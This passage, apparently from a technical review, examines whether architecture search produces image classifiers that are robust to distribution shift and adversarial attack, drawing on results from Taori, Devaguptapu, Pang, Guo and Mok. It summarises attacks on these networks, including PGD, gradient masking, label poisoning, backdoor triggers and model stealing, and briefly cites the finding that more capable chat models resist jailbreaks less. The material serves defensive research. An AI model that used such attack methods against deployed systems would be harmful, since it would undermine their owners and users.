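$$\beta(x, y) = \text{expit}\big(w_x \, \text{logit}(x) + w_y \, \text{logit}(y) + b\big),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the model's accuracies on the two sets. They also tried this on CIFAR-10.2, another re-collected version of CIFAR-10. With a single clean test set, models trained on ImageNet had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points. With two, it fell to 0.6.

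Most comparisons between searched and hand-designed networks avoid this problem because both networks are trained on the same images. It returns when one of them is trained on extra data. CLIP, a family of models trained on images and their captions from the web, lost about 6 points on ImageNetV2, where most ImageNet models lose about 12. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) found that this advantage came from the more diverse training images and hardly at all from the captions or the training method. CLIP models trained on ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr captions fell roughly on the ordinary ImageNet line. The paper also cites earlier results that CLIP's architecture and size made no difference to its robustness. If a searched network shows several points of effective robustness,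 its training data are the first thing to check.

A value of $\rho$ also applies to only one shift. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, tested 55 models pre-trained on other data before their final training on ImageNet. None had more than 1.80 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but some had a substantial amount on ImageNet Sketch, which consists of black-and-white drawings. Cohen-Wang and colleagues think pre-training helps when the shifted data contain something new, such as drawings, and does little when familiar things appear in different combinations.

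How robust a network is to one kind of shift can depend on how strong the shift is. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on handwritten digits, some clean and some slightly noisy, and tested them at ten noise levels. The networks that did best at level four lost more than 10% of their accuracy at level five, and networks that did well under mild noise were often significantly worse than others under strong noise. A score that averages over severities, as mCE does, can hide such a reversal.

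The line can also slope downward, which is a more serious problem. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* uses the example of training photographs in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. Researchers call such a link between background and label a spurious correlation. A model can raise its clean accuracy by using the background to identify the animal. If the shifted photographs put cows on sand and camels on grass, the models that rely most on this shortcut will have the highest clean accuracy and the lowest shifted accuracy.

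Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that higher clean accuracy can go with lower shifted accuracy in real data. Their main example is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the shifted test images come from a different hospital. They took ten copies of one architecture that differed only in their random starting points, and retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds for one to ten epochs. Within nearly every copy, the versions with higher clean accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. The differences in clean accuracy were small, but the pattern became obvious when they used a training method that pushes models to rely on different features. They also found this pattern, with varying strength, in four of five further datasets.

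Teney and colleagues attribute earlier studies' failure to see this to their choice of models. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten copies together and kept only the versions trained for ten epochs, the downward pattern disappeared. Earlier studies had mostly varied the architecture, and different architectures often behave alike. An upward trend may therefore partly reflect which models the researchers included.

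This matters for the claim that a search for accuracy also finds robust networks, because where the slope is negative, choosing candidates by clean accuracy selects against robustness, and a better search finds less robust networks. The formula for $\rho$ still works if the baseline models lie close to a downward line. If they show no clear trend, $\beta$ predicts very little, and $\rho$ mostly measures how far a model is from the average.

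Popular test sets may also overstate the robustness of accurate models. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, work out when a shift can reveal that a model relies on spurious correlations. Under those conditions, clean and shifted accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. Most leading benchmarks do show one, so they are poor tests of this weakness. A network whose shifted accuracy on such a benchmark is as high as its clean accuracy predicts could still be relying on background grass to identify cows.

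Even when models with higher ordinary accuracy do better on a shifted test set as a whole, they can do worse on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used an algorithm to search for groups of shifted images that show this reversal. Such a search will probably find some groups by chance. But some of the groups it found are harder to attribute to chance, because they made up more than half of the test set and their images shared recognisable content.

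A paper reporting effective robustness should therefore plot the baseline models, so that readers can see whether they fall on a line and which way it slopes. The need for this check doesn't make raw shifted accuracy a better measure of robustness.

### Robustness gained through accuracy

One could object that this subtraction is irrelevant to choosing a model. A user whose photographs will be blurry or badly lit wants a network that classifies them correctly, whether that comes from robustness itself or from higher accuracy overall. Model B beats model A on both clean and shifted images, so on this view there is no reason to deploy A.

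The objection is right about deployment. Accuracy under shift is the right measure for choosing between two finished networks, provided the shift in the test resembles the one the user expects. If a search is the most efficient way to get a more accurate network, it may also be the most efficient way to get better results under shift.

Taori and colleagues call clean accuracy a confounder, but when the question is what search contributes, it is more like an intermediate step, because search raises clean accuracy and shifted accuracy rises with it. Relative robustness measures the total effect of search on shifted accuracy, and effective robustness measures the part that doesn't come from higher clean accuracy. If that part is zero, search improves robustness only by improving clean accuracy. There would also be no reason to spend compute on attacks or corrupted images during the search if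 searching for accuracy alone gave the same result.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised the same issue for language models in *Safetywashing*, which examined whether benchmarks meant to measure safety mostly measure capability. They combined chat models' results on a dozen knowledge and reasoning benchmarks into one capability score, using the weighted sum that varied most across models. Then they computed Spearman's rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. It was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, while the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, had correlations between −0.28 and −0.43, so more capable models tended to be less resistant. About half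 of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability, and Ren and colleagues want developers to publish this correlation with every new safety benchmark. They also complain that later work moved away from the scores controlling for capability that image corruption researchers had proposed. A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since a particular method could lift a model well above the trend. Detecting such an effect requires removing the trend and looking at what remains. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) does this for language models under shift. It removes the part of each result that ordinary performance predicts, then checks whether the remaining parts correlate across different shifted datasets.

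### Comparing networks under attack

Accuracy under adversarial attack usually doesn't rise with clean accuracy, so there is no upward trend to subtract. Ren and colleagues also tested 63 adversarially trained ImageNet models, using PGD with a bound of 8/255. The correlation between clean and robust accuracy was −0.42, whereas the correlation between ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy was 0.98. A negative correlation is not surprising, because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy.

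A searched network may look more robust than its rival only because its developers trained it against stronger attacks, or less robust only because they trained it against weaker ones. Measuring the equivalent of effective robustness means giving all the networks the same training, attacking them in the same way, and comparing their robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy. The training has to match in the size of the attacks, the number of attack steps, the number of epochs, and any extra data.

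Two networks rarely have exactly the same clean accuracy. Suppose that after adversarial training, a searched network reaches 82% clean and 53% robust accuracy, and a hand-designed one reaches 86% and 50%. The searched network may be better at resisting attacks, or it may just be trading more clean accuracy for robustness. To tell which, one can train both networks several times with attacks of different sizes and plot robust against clean accuracy for each. If the hand-designed network also reaches 53% robust accuracy when its clean accuracy falls to 82%, the search has gained nothing. If it reaches only 51% there, the searched architecture has an advantage of two points.

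This takes several rounds of adversarial training for each network. It takes less compute to train many baseline architectures once each, all with the same recipe, and fit $\beta$ to their clean and robust accuracies. Measurements that cover an entire search space, such as those of Jung and colleagues, can be used for this fit. The result holds only for that recipe, because an architecture can rank very differently after standard training than after adversarial training, as RobNet-free did in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues.

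## Networks searched for accuracy alone, under attack

Devaguptapu and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test the indirect form of the claim, that a search for accuracy alone also finds robust networks. They compared five searched and five hand-designed networks, none of them adversarially trained. Every attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

| Network | Clean (%) | FGSM | F-FGSM | PGD | APGD |
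|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hand-designed* | | | | | |
| ResNet-18 | 93.48 | 52.43 | 48.33 | 24.27 | 23.13 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.38 | 50.05 | 45.78 | 23.45 | 22.35 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.76 | 50.94 | 47.14 | 24.06 | 22.66 |
| DenseNet-169 | 94.74 | 53.53 | 49.47 | 26.21 | 24.35 |
| VGG-16 | 94.07 | 52.42 | 46.16 | 20.03 | 18.63 |
| *Searched* | | | | | |
| DARTS | 97.03 | 58.53 | 45.03 | 7.09 | 6.10 |
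| P-DARTS | 97.12 | 58.67 | 47.62 | 9.31 | 7.98 |
| PC-DARTS | 97.05 | 60.55 | 48.65 | 9.84 | 8.36 |
| NSGA-Net | 96.94 | 66.08 | 56.16 | 11.10 | 9.82 |
| ProxylessNAS | 97.92 | 51.73 | 58.38 | 3.22 | 4.24 |

F-FGSM is a one-step attack like FGSM, but it starts from a random point within the bound. PGD took ten steps of size 2/255, and APGD used ten random restarts.

DARTS beats ResNet-18 by 3.6 points on clean images and by 6.1 points under FGSM, but falls 17 points behind under PGD. Adding a random start to FGSM, as F-FGSM does, is enough to put DARTS behind. Under PGD, the best searched network (11.10%) is well below the worst hand-designed one (20.03%). The abstract's "free add-on" claim therefore fits the FGSM results but not the PGD results.

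The ImageNet results are mixed, although Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that the advantage of hand-designed networks grows with larger datasets and harder tasks. DenseNet-169 has the highest top-five accuracy in the main comparison, meaning the right class is most often among its top five predictions. It scores 10.46% under PGD, against 6.48% for ProxylessNAS. But ResNet-18 and VGG-16 do worse than all six searched networks in that comparison. EfficientNet-B4, an enlarged version of a network found by search, reaches 16.99%, higher than every hand-designed network in the study. On Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs in 102 classes, DARTS has 19.29% accuracy under PGD, higher than four of the five hand-designed networks.

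On ImageNet, ResNet-18 keeps 21.65% accuracy under APGD with ten restarts but 2.41% under PGD, even though APGD should be the stronger attack. Perhaps APGD stopped working on an image once the top label was wrong, which can easily leave the right class among the top five.

### How a stronger attack can reverse the order

The single full-size step of FGSM works well if the loss keeps rising in the direction of the step, and badly if it bends.

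Suppose that only one input value matters and that the attacker can raise it by any amount $\delta$ up to 1. Let the correct class lead its nearest rival by

$$1 - 4\delta + 3.5\delta^2.$$

The slope at $\delta = 0$ is −4, so FGSM raises $\delta$ by the full amount, to 1. The lead is then 0.5, and the network still answers correctly. PGD with steps of 0.25 finds the adversarial example that FGSM skipped, because its second step reaches $\delta = 0.5$, where the lead is −0.125 and the answer is wrong. Suppose a second network has a lead of $1 - 0.8\delta$. Both attacks go to $\delta = 1$, and both fail. The two networks look equally robust under FGSM, although only the second one is robust. A network that behaves like the first on many images can outperform others under FGSM and do much worse than they do under PGD.

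Training can have a similar effect. Croce and Hein ran PGD on a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every input value, and the attack hardly worked. Dividing the network's outputs by a constant, which changes none of its predictions, restored the gradients and made the measurement much more accurate. So a training recipe that makes a network very confident can raise its measured robust accuracy without making it more robust.

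The networks in the table were trained with different recipes. Devaguptapu and colleagues either downloaded trained networks or trained them until they matched the accuracy in the original papers. Searched networks usually come with long, elaborate training recipes, and the standard one for DARTS runs for 600 epochs. When Pang and colleagues trained every network for 600 epochs with the same recipe, their ResNet reached 96.6% clean accuracy and DARTS reached 97.0%. Most of the clean-accuracy gap in the table therefore seems to come from training, and some of the gap under PGD may too.

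Across the ten networks, clean accuracy and PGD accuracy have a Spearman rank correlation of −0.82. The ensembles that Devaguptapu and colleagues built from random DARTS cells fit this pattern, averaging 93.77% on clean images and 21.68% under PGD, close to the hand-designed networks with similar clean accuracy. Because there are so few networks, and their architectures and training recipes vary together, the table can't establish whether architecture or recipe explains the correlation.

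### Gradient masking

Another possible cause is gradient masking, the lack of gradients that an attack can use. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Masking can be accidental, and they list five signs of it:

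- one-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones;
- attacks without access to the network's gradients succeed more often than attacks with access;
- an attack fails on some images even when it may change them without limit;
- random sampling within the bound finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none;
- a larger bound does not increase the attack's success.

Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not cover every case. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds another sign, a large gap between results under one-step attacks and under other attacks, including iterative ones. By that standard, the FGSM results for searched networks look suspicious, because DARTS loses 51 points between FGSM and PGD while ResNet-18 loses 28. But the gap is weak evidence here, since many undefended networks resist FGSM fairly well and then collapse under PGD.

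Masking makes attacks fail, so it can make a network look more robust than it is, but it cannot explain why the searched networks do badly under PGD. PGD found adversarial examples for about 90% of the test images that DARTS had classified correctly. The 20 to 26% accuracy of the hand-designed networks under PGD is less certain, because it could count images on which the attack merely got stuck.

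Devaguptapu and colleagues ran one test that could have helped. They made adversarial examples on one network and tried them on the others, which needs no gradients from the target. ResNet-18 kept only 9.59% accuracy on examples made with a ResNet-18, compared with 24.27% when PGD attacked it directly. This would be the second sign on the list, but the scores on these examples are so uniform that they look more like the result of an error in preparing the images than of a successful attack. ResNet-18 scored between 9.51% and 9.60% whichever of four networks supplied the examples, and all ten targets scored between about 8% and 14%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

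APGD lowers most of the scores by only one or two points, so PGD's fixed step size was probably not a big problem. But APGD also follows gradients, so masking could weaken it too. The study used a single bound, so it doesn't show how attack success grows as the bound increases. Its results therefore don't show whether the hand-designed networks' scores reflect masking, real robustness or differences in training.

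### Replications at the full bound

In *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022), Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes attacked published networks from two evolutionary searches, DENSER and NSGA-Net, along with a hand-designed WideResNet for comparison. None of the networks had any defence. The main iterative attack was the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start.

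| Network | FGSM (%) | FGSM, 10 random starts | BIM, 10 steps | BIM, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet (hand-designed) | 28.85 | 11.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| DENSER | 16.37 | 6.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NSGA-Net, whole-network search | 35.08 | 9.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NSGA-Net, best of three from cell search | 55.06 | 26.92 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Most of the searched networks again do better in the FGSM column, but a slightly stronger attack again changes the order. The network from NSGA-Net's whole-network search drops below the WideResNet when FGSM is run with ten random starts. Under 50 steps of BIM, every network's accuracy is at or near zero, so the networks cannot be ranked.

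A second experiment by Valentim and colleagues suggests why Devaguptapu and colleagues measured 11% for NSGA-Net and over 20% for hand-designed networks at the same bound. The NSGA-Net code rescales each colour channel before the image enters the network, which makes any change to the pixels about four times larger. If the attacker applies the bound of 8/255 after this rescaling, the real limit on the pixels is only about 2/255. When attacked this way, the three networks from NSGA-Net's cell search scored 61 to 64% under FGSM and 8 to 13% under ten steps of BIM. Devaguptapu and colleagues report 66% and 11%.

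The match suggests that they also applied the bound to rescaled images, but one would have to check their code to be sure. If they did this in a similar way for all ten networks, their comparison is still fair but describes a weaker attack, whereas the ranking means little if they did it for only some.

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) report similar results in *NERO-Net*. They trained the NSGA-Net architecture ten times from scratch and attacked it at 8/255. Of the images it had classified correctly before the attack, it still got 39.73% right under FGSM and none under 20 steps of PGD. A network they had evolved specifically for accuracy under FGSM got 47.88% right under FGSM and 0.13% under PGD, and they write that calling it robust would be misleading.

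DENSER was the one exception in the 2022 experiments. When the attacker instead had to keep the $\ell_2$ distance (the square root of the sum of squared changes) below 0.5, DENSER kept 18.10% accuracy under the strongest attack, while every other network fell below 1%. This may be a real advantage of an evolved design, but DENSER's accuracy was still falling as the attack got stronger, from 24.13% with 50 steps to 21.76% with 100, and Valentim and colleagues do not settle on a cause. An attack that doesn't use gradients would be a natural next test.

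### Seventeen networks under one training recipe

An ordinary PGD attack at 8/255 can reduce every undefended network's accuracy to zero, so detecting differences between them requires a smaller bound or a harder task for the attacker. Pang and colleagues used both to compare networks from ten search methods, one of which draws architectures at random, with seven hand-designed networks. All had the same optimiser, batch size, learning-rate schedule and number of epochs. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 ran from 95.1% to 97.2%, and the range was only 0.7 points without VGG. The comparison therefore largely separates the effect of architecture from the effects of training recipe and clean accuracy, which are mixed together in the earlier table.

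In the main test, PGD succeeded only if it made the network predict a particular wrong class. In the easy version, this was the class the network ranked second most likely, and in the hard version it was the least likely class. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded against the searched networks in over 90% of trials in the easy version and over 75% in the hard one. The hand-designed networks generally resisted the attack better on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

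They also ran an attack that counts any wrong class as a success, and varied the bound. The hand-designed networks did better at every bound, but the gap narrowed as the bound grew and the attack's success rate against both groups approached 100%. This agrees with the zeros that Valentim and colleagues found at 8/255. The advantage of hand-designed networks therefore holds mainly against weak or restricted attackers.

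The searched networks also tended to fail on the same images. At a bound of 4/255, attacks targeting the least likely class succeeded against seven searched networks on more than 300 of 1,000 images, but against seven hand-designed networks on fewer than ten. The comparison is a little uneven because there were ten searched networks and only seven hand-designed ones. Still, the overlap suggests that the searched networks share a weakness, and it means that they provide less evidence than ten unrelated designs would.

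To check whether the gap depended on PGD, Pang and colleagues used NES, an attack that uses only the network's outputs. It estimates the gradient from how those outputs differ at random points around the image. The searched networks were again more vulnerable, especially in the hard version. This makes it less likely that the hand-designed networks only seemed more robust because their gradients were broken. It doesn't rule out gradient masking, though, because NES also follows a slope and can get stuck where the loss is flat or jagged.

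They found similar gaps for attacks of other kinds:

- **Poisoning.** When they gave 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images random wrong labels, the searched networks lost about four points more accuracy than the hand-designed ones. (*Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off* (2024) studies a different danger, in which poisoned data lead the search itself to choose a poor architecture.)
- **Backdoors.** An attack that teaches a network to output a chosen class whenever an image contains a trigger pattern worked nearly every time on most searched networks for CIFAR-10, and cost them less than 3% in clean accuracy.
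- **Model stealing.** An attacker who could only send queries and read the answers generally built closer copies of the searched networks.

Later papers have repeated the conclusion more often than they have tested it. Zhu and colleagues, for example, state in their abstract that searched networks tend to be more vulnerable, and give this as a reason for proposing a more robust search.

### Candidates judged before they converge

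Pang and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to searches comparing candidates before their weights settle, which saves computation. DARTS is an extreme case because it trains the weights for only one step per architecture update. Architectures that learn fast early on therefore score well, whether or not they would be best after full training.

They then ask what makes an architecture learn fast, and give two properties. The first is a smooth loss, meaning that the gradient changes little when the weights change a little. Formally, the gradient has a Lipschitz constant $M$ if, for any two settings of the weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

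$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta')\| \le M \, \|\theta - \theta'\|.$$

A small $M$ means a smooth loss, and each training step can then rely on the gradient for longer. The other property is low gradient variance. Training estimates the gradient from a few images at a time, and if different images give similar gradients $g$, so that

$$\text{Var}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\|g - \mathbb{E}[g]\|^2\big]$$

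is small, the estimate is reliable. Before training, the variance was more than a hundred times smaller in the searched networks than in the hand-designed ones. Plots of the loss also looked flatter for DARTS and ENAS, another searched network, than for ResNet and DenseNet.

The smoothness described so far is with respect to the weights, but an adversarial attack changes the image. A theorem in the paper shows that if the weight matrix of each layer is normalised and the gradient with respect to the weights has Lipschitz constant $M$, then the gradient with respect to the input has Lipschitz constant $M/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of input values. A loss that is smooth in the weights is then also smooth in the input. This helps PGD because the gradient at one point is still close to the gradient a few steps later.

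The other attacks are also consistent with this explanation. Smooth losses and consistent gradients help a network fit its training data closely, including any poisoned examples, and a smoother function is easier to copy from a limited number of queries.

This seems to conflict with searches that try to make networks smooth in the input as a defence. RACL, for instance, which Gambella and colleagues include among the searches for robust networks, limits an approximate Lipschitz constant. But "smooth" can refer to two quantities, and Jung and colleagues measure them separately. One is the size of the gradient, which says how fast the output changes when the image changes. The other is the curvature, which says how fast the gradient itself changes. Write $M_x$ for the Lipschitz constant of the gradient with respect to the input. The most that an attacker with bound $\epsilon$ can add to the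 loss is then at most

$$\epsilon \, \|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} M_x \, n \, \epsilon^2.$$

A defender wants both terms to be small. Limiting how fast the output can change keeps the first term small. Smoothness in Pang and colleagues' sense concerns $M_x$, which appears in the second term. A network with low curvature can still have a large gradient, in which case the loss rises steeply in a straight line and the network is easy to attack.

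The formula also exposes a weak point in their explanation. For a gradient of a given size, lower curvature reduces the damage an attacker can do, and helps the attacker only by making that damage easier to find. If hand-designed networks resist PGD because their gradients are poor guides, then many of their adversarial examples still exist and PGD misses them, which is gradient masking. The measured gap would then be partly an artefact of the attack. Measuring the size of the input gradients in both groups, and attacking both without gradients, would help to show whether it is.

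The FGSM results also count against the idea that searched networks have unusually low curvature in the input. If they did, one large step should work almost as well as many small ones. But in both CIFAR-10 tables above, several searched networks resist FGSM better than hand-designed ones and then lose almost all their accuracy under an iterative attack. Those networks were trained differently, so the results don't directly refute the idea. The loss plots also vary the image in two random directions, which may be a poor guide to the directions an attacker would choose.

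### The search or the search space

Under the early-convergence explanation, the search causes the vulnerability. Alternatively, the search space may contain mostly vulnerable networks, so that any choice from it would do badly. Randomly drawn architectures come from the same space, but the search didn't select them, so testing them can distinguish between the two explanations.

Devaguptapu and colleagues stacked random DARTS cells into full-size networks and trained them with the usual DARTS recipe. Accuracy under PGD averaged 14.47% over four runs, with a spread of 4.70, compared with 7.09 to 9.84% for the three searched DARTS-type networks. They conclude that the search, rather than the search space, causes the weakness. The random networks used a greater variety of operations in each cell, which the researchers suggest may explain the difference.

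Four runs with such a large spread are weak evidence, and the random networks also had lower clean accuracy, 95.57% against about 97%. The random networks were still well below the 20 to 26% of the hand-designed networks. If the numbers are right, selection explains some of the gap, and the search space, the training recipe or both explain the rest.

Pang and colleagues' results are less clear on this point. They note that their randomly sampled architectures are an exception to the pattern for backdoors and for membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether an image was in the training data. They infer from this that the weakness comes from the particular architectures that searches tend to select. But they note no such exception for PGD, the attack that matters most here. All ten methods in the study build networks from repeated cells with a similar set of operations,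 so a shared weakness could also come from the search space.

### Deeper cells and fewer skip connections

The nine architectures that came from an actual search have wide, shallow cells, with an average of 2.8 connections on the longest path from input to output. Most of the cells contain more than one skip connection. Earlier work had linked wide, shallow cells to fast convergence. Skip connections help gradients travel back through the network during training, and an attacker can use the same gradients.

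Pang and colleagues therefore changed the DARTS cell in two ways. They made it deeper, replaced its skip connections with convolutions, or did both, and repeated the targeted PGD attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Cell | Attack success, easiest class (%) | Attack success, hardest class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original DARTS | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Deeper | 88.3 | 72.7 |
| Skip connections replaced | 93.0 | 75.0 |
| Both changes | 82.0 | 65.6 |

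Both changes help, and they help more together, though the best variant still fails in most trials. The improvement supports the link between these features and vulnerability. It supports the rest of the explanation less directly, because changing a finished cell doesn't show that early evaluation produced it.

The changes also have drawbacks. One way to get deeper cells is to train candidates for longer before comparing them, which slows the search. Deeper cells are also harder to fit to clean data, and they lost more accuracy when Pang and colleagues poisoned the training set, so protection against one attack left the networks more vulnerable to another.

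Adversarial training is the more obvious remedy, but its results varied between searched networks. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the DARTS network was about as accurate and as robust as the hand-designed networks, while the network from DrNAS, another gradient-based search, was less accurate and less robust. A search for clean accuracy can therefore find an architecture that responds well to adversarial training, but it does not score architectures on that response.

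## Searching for resistance to attack directly

Other searches score candidates on attacked images, or with a formula meant to predict each candidate's performance under attack. Adversarially training thousands of architectures separately would take far too long, so Guo, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, adversarially trained a single supernet and evaluated its subnetworks. In later searches, researchers usually try to beat the resulting RobNet networks.

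### The search behind RobNet

The RobNet cell has two inputs and four inner nodes, which gives 14 edges. An edge can carry a 3×3 separable convolution (a cheaper kind that filters each channel on its own and then mixes the channels), a skip connection, both, or neither. That makes 4¹⁴, or about 270 million, possible cells, including ones that resemble the blocks of ResNet and DenseNet. The search had four steps:

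1. Train the supernet adversarially. For each batch of images, switch on a random subnetwork, run seven-step PGD against it, and update its weights on the attacked images.
2. Draw 1,000 subnetworks at random, with the weights they inherit from the supernet.
3. Fine-tune each one for three epochs of adversarial training. This raised robust accuracy considerably, because the shared weights are a compromise between all the candidates.
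4. Attack each subnetwork with PGD on validation images and rank them by accuracy.

The average was 50.3%. Most subnetworks were close to that, the best reached about 52%, and some did far worse. Within this space, choosing the best subnetwork gains only a point or two over the average, and avoiding the bad designs matters more.

Guo and colleagues wanted to know what the good designs had in common. They took the top 300 and the bottom 300, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart from 28 yes-or-no facts about each cell, one for each operation on each edge. It classified 98.7% of the 600 cells correctly. They report this figure for the cells used in training, but a rule with so few weights could not fit 600 random labels that well, so the pattern is probably real. Nearly all the weights were positive, which means that almost any extra connection went with higher robust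 accuracy. They summarise this as density,

$$D = \frac{\text{number of operations present}}{\text{number of operations possible}},$$

and find a strong correlation between $D$ and accuracy under PGD.

Denser cells usually contain more convolutions and so more parameters, and larger networks tend to do better in adversarial training anyway. But half of the 28 weights belong to skip connections, which add no parameters, so size is probably not the whole explanation. Guo and colleagues also compared cells with similar numbers of convolutions. In small and medium cells, robust accuracy was higher when more of the convolutions were on edges between consecutive nodes, but in large cells their placement made no obvious difference.

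They then let every cell in the network have its own design. That space is far too large to sample in the same way, so they looked for a cheap test to reject bad candidates early. For cell $l$ they multiplied the input and output feature maps at each position and averaged over positions, which gives a matrix $G_l(x)$ for an image $x$. The test measures how much an attack changes this matrix,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \big\| G_l(x) - G_l(x') \big\|_2^2,$$

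where $x'$ is the attacked version of $x$ and $N$ is the number of images. In 50 sampled networks, a larger change in the deeper cells went with a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy. A small gap is an imperfect target, since a network with poor clean accuracy has little to lose. The network they selected this way is RobNet-free.

They trained all the networks below with seven-step PGD and attacked them with 100-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

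| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | PGD, 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 78.38 | 45.10 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 79.15 | 45.35 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 | 82.72 | 47.46 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 | 86.43 | 46.90 |
| RobNet-medium | 5.7 | 78.33 | 48.96 |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.4 | 85.69 | 50.26 |
| RobNet-free | 5.5 | 82.79 | 52.57 |

RobNet-free is 5.1 points more robust than DenseNet-121, with almost the same clean accuracy and fewer parameters. RobNet-medium is 3.9 points more robust than ResNet-18 at equal clean accuracy. The direct form of the claim needs comparisons like these, because neither higher clean accuracy nor a lack of adversarial training in the other networks can explain the lead.

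### RobNet against better-trained rivals

The lead is smaller on two of the three other datasets tested. Guo and colleagues took the architectures they had found on CIFAR-10 and adversarially trained them on those three. Under 100-step PGD, RobNet-free beat ResNet-50 by 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR-100 (23.87% against 22.38%), by 1.8 on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and by 8.4 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Guo and colleagues give no clean accuracies for these tests, and they left out DenseNet-121, which had been more robust than ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

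The training recipe matters even on CIFAR-10. In *AdvRush*, Mok, Na and colleagues (2021) retrained RobNet-free and several rivals with identical settings. DenseNet-121 improved to 85.95% clean accuracy and 49.92% under 100-step PGD. RobNet-free reached 85.00% and 51.14%, so its lead under PGD fell from 5.1 points to 1.2. Under AutoAttack, RobNet-free scored 48.56% and DenseNet-121 scored 47.46%. P-DARTS, found by a search for clean accuracy alone, nearly matched RobNet-free with 48.52%.

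RobNet-free may do somewhat better with its original training. *DSRNA* (Hosseini, Yang and Xie, 2021) reports 50.13% for it under AutoAttack. The paper's PGD figures for RobNet-free are identical to those of Guo and colleagues, so the attack was probably run on the original weights. But the paper gives no AutoAttack score for DenseNet-121 with its original training, so we can't use this figure to measure RobNet-free's lead over DenseNet-121.

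Changing one training setting is enough to reorder the networks. In the supplement to *AdvRush* (2021), Mok and colleagues raise weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0.0001 to 0.0005 and measure accuracy under 20-step PGD:

| Network | Weight decay 0.0001 (%) | Weight decay 0.0005 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvRush | 53.07 | 54.61 |
| RobNet-free | 52.09 | 50.38 |
| P-DARTS | 51.32 | 50.07 |
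| RACL | 50.62 | 52.75 |
| DenseNet-121 | 50.49 | 51.15 |
| DARTS | 50.45 | 53.14 |
| ResNet-18 | 45.86 | 47.06 |

DARTS moves from sixth to second and RobNet-free from second to fifth. AdvRush stays first and ResNet-18 last, but Kendall's rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.24. Each entry comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the change in rankings. Either way, a lead of one or two points under a single training recipe is weak evidence that an architecture is more robust in general.

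### Penalties on curvature and slope

How much an attacker can increase the loss depends on its slope and curvature around the image. Several searches penalise one of these properties instead of running attacks.

AdvRush, the search by Mok and colleagues, penalises curvature. It adds a term to the upper level of a DARTS search:

$$\min_\alpha \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) + \gamma \, \big\| \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x + hz) - \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x) \big\|.$$

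Here $z$ is the unit vector in the direction FGSM would move the image, and $h$ is the step length. If the gradient hardly changes along this step, the loss is nearly linear there and the penalty is small. The search runs for 50 epochs without the penalty, because the curvature of a randomly initialised supernet is not meaningful, and then for ten more with it.

The justification is a theorem that the worst-case loss is proportional to the largest curvature if the gradient points in the direction of that curvature. *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Feng, Ou and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements of this alignment on CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it. AdvRush measures curvature in a supernet with standard training, where the condition holds less well.

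After adversarial training, the AdvRush network had 87.30% clean accuracy and 50.05% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 2 and 1.5 points higher than P-DARTS. Mok and colleagues repeated the search with four other values of $\gamma$, and all four networks scored between 49.1% and 49.6% under AutoAttack, still above every rival in their comparison, which makes it less likely that the first result was luck. The penalty's contribution is less clear. The same 60-epoch search without the penalty produced a network with 52.03% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 50.45% for the published DARTS network and 53.07% for AdvRush. More than half of the improvement over DARTS therefore came without the penalty, although the penalty did raise clean accuracy by 3.3 points.

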